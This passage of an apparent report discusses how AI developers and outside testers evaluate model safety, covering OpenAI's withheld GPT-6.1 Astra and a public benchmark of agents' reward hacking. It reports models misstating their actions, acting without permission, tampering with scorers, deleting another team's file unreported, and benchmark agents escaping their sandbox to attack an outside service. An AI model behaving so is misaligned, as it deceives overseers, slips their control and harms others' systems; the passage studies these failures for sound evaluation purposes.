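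OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations when it announces smaller updates. It publishes system cards, which describe a model's safety testing, for big new launches. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, and it later admitted that the release notes had contained too little about the changes. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT under the same name since its launch in May 2024. A system card published at launch can't describe the safety of every version, and a count of safety results by named release, like the one by Röttger and colleagues, would not show an update like this.

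### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October 2026. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from 28 September, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely.

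GPT-6.1 Astra regressed in two areas. The first was deception. The model did not always tell users the truth about which actions it had taken. The second was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would continue a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release and was concentrating on the safety of future models. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also writes that the company would not release the model. The Associated Press called the decision a delay.

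The regression seems closely related to the improvement in capability. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying after a setback will finish more tasks, but when the setback is a missing permission, it may also look for a way round it.

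As with refusal rates, a useful test has to count errors in both directions, here unauthorised actions and unnecessary requests for permission.

OpenAI appears to have compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model and also held it to a fixed minimum, since Jain spoke of regressions and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model failed both checks, so this case doesn't show which one OpenAI would have followed if the model had passed only one. The statement in Beaumont's story includes no scores, so readers can't tell how far the model regressed or how far below the minimum it was.

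The contrast with GPT-4o is clearest on deception. In May 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception tests to track progress. Sixteen months later, a poor result on deception helped to stop the release of a more capable model. This is consistent with the promise to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. Stopping the release was also disruptive, because the planned debut was only days or weeks away.

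But other pressures may have influenced the decision. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These circumstances gave the company more reason than usual to be cautious, and the same test results might have led to a different decision at another time.

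One successful check also can't show how often checks work. Companies rarely publicise the models they hold back, and outsiders can't test an unreleased model to see whether the concern was justified. GPT-4o's failure became known because millions of people could use the model.

OpenAI has since described checks that begin well before release. On the day of the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra, it published guidelines under which developers should document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the full version of this documentation a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and treats it as a long-term aim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the work into three stages: containing models during research, testing alignment and monitoring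 behaviour while staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misalignment after public release.

Testing before staff use is especially important for agents. A chat model that gives bad advice mostly does harm after release, but an agent with access to tools can delete files or enter other people's systems while it is still being used internally. A check just before the public launch would be too late to prevent some of that harm.

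### Cheating rates measured from outside

Buyers can't repeat OpenAI's internal tests, but some outside measurements now cover similar behaviour. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has published scores for 20 models.

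*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the main forms of cheating. An agent may tamper with the program that scores it, reach its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache (a store of reusable software files) that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

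The results differ enormously:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Toxicity and refusal scores would do little to predict these figures. The request to clear a cache is harmless, so the agent has nothing to refuse, and it can delete the wrong file without producing any toxic text. A paper could accurately report unchanged scores on ToxiGen and HarmBench even if its model had become much more likely to cheat.

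This gap matters because many reasoning papers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which any way of fooling the program that checks the answers earns the same reward as an honest solution. This training could therefore increase cheating, which the papers' usual safety checks don't cover. Learning to cheat may also lead to worse behaviour. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misaligned behaviour.

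The consequences can reach beyond a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

The largest differences in the table are far too big to be due to chance, but the small ones could be. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If GPT-6.2 Astra's result rests on a similar amount of information, the 95% interval for the 3.3-point difference between the two models is roughly −0.3 to +6.9 points. The test can distinguish a careful model from a reckless one, but it isn't precise enough for a developer to show that an update is at most 1 point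 worse.

Different patterns of cheating can also produce the same average. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. So would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might find and correct, while the second could cheat almost anywhere. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can see whether a model's cheating is concentrated in a few of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios.

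Comparing model generations gives outsiders a rough non-regression check. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 10 points lower than Claude Opus 5's, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Google comparison is looser, since a Flash model is not necessarily the predecessor of every Gemini 4 model. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of 0.8% is encouraging after the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra, because cheating overlaps with deception and exceeding permission. But Gray Swan tests released models, so its tracker can't show how much of an improvement that rate is.

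A good result on cheating doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheated less than Google's newest models, but Google's were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The tracker also measures sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process had not tested in April 2025, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. An average of all 17 benchmarks could hide these differences, just as the Olmo 3 safety average hid the fall in refusals.

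Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, so readers can't inspect them. It funds the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom may appear in its rankings.

The tracker leaves the choice of an acceptable rate to whoever deploys the model. If a company's tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent given 1,000 tasks a day would cheat on about eight of them at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and 628 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Most everyday work probably offers fewer such opportunities. Eight cases a day might be tolerable if the agent drafts reports that somebody reads, but not if it can delete another team's files.
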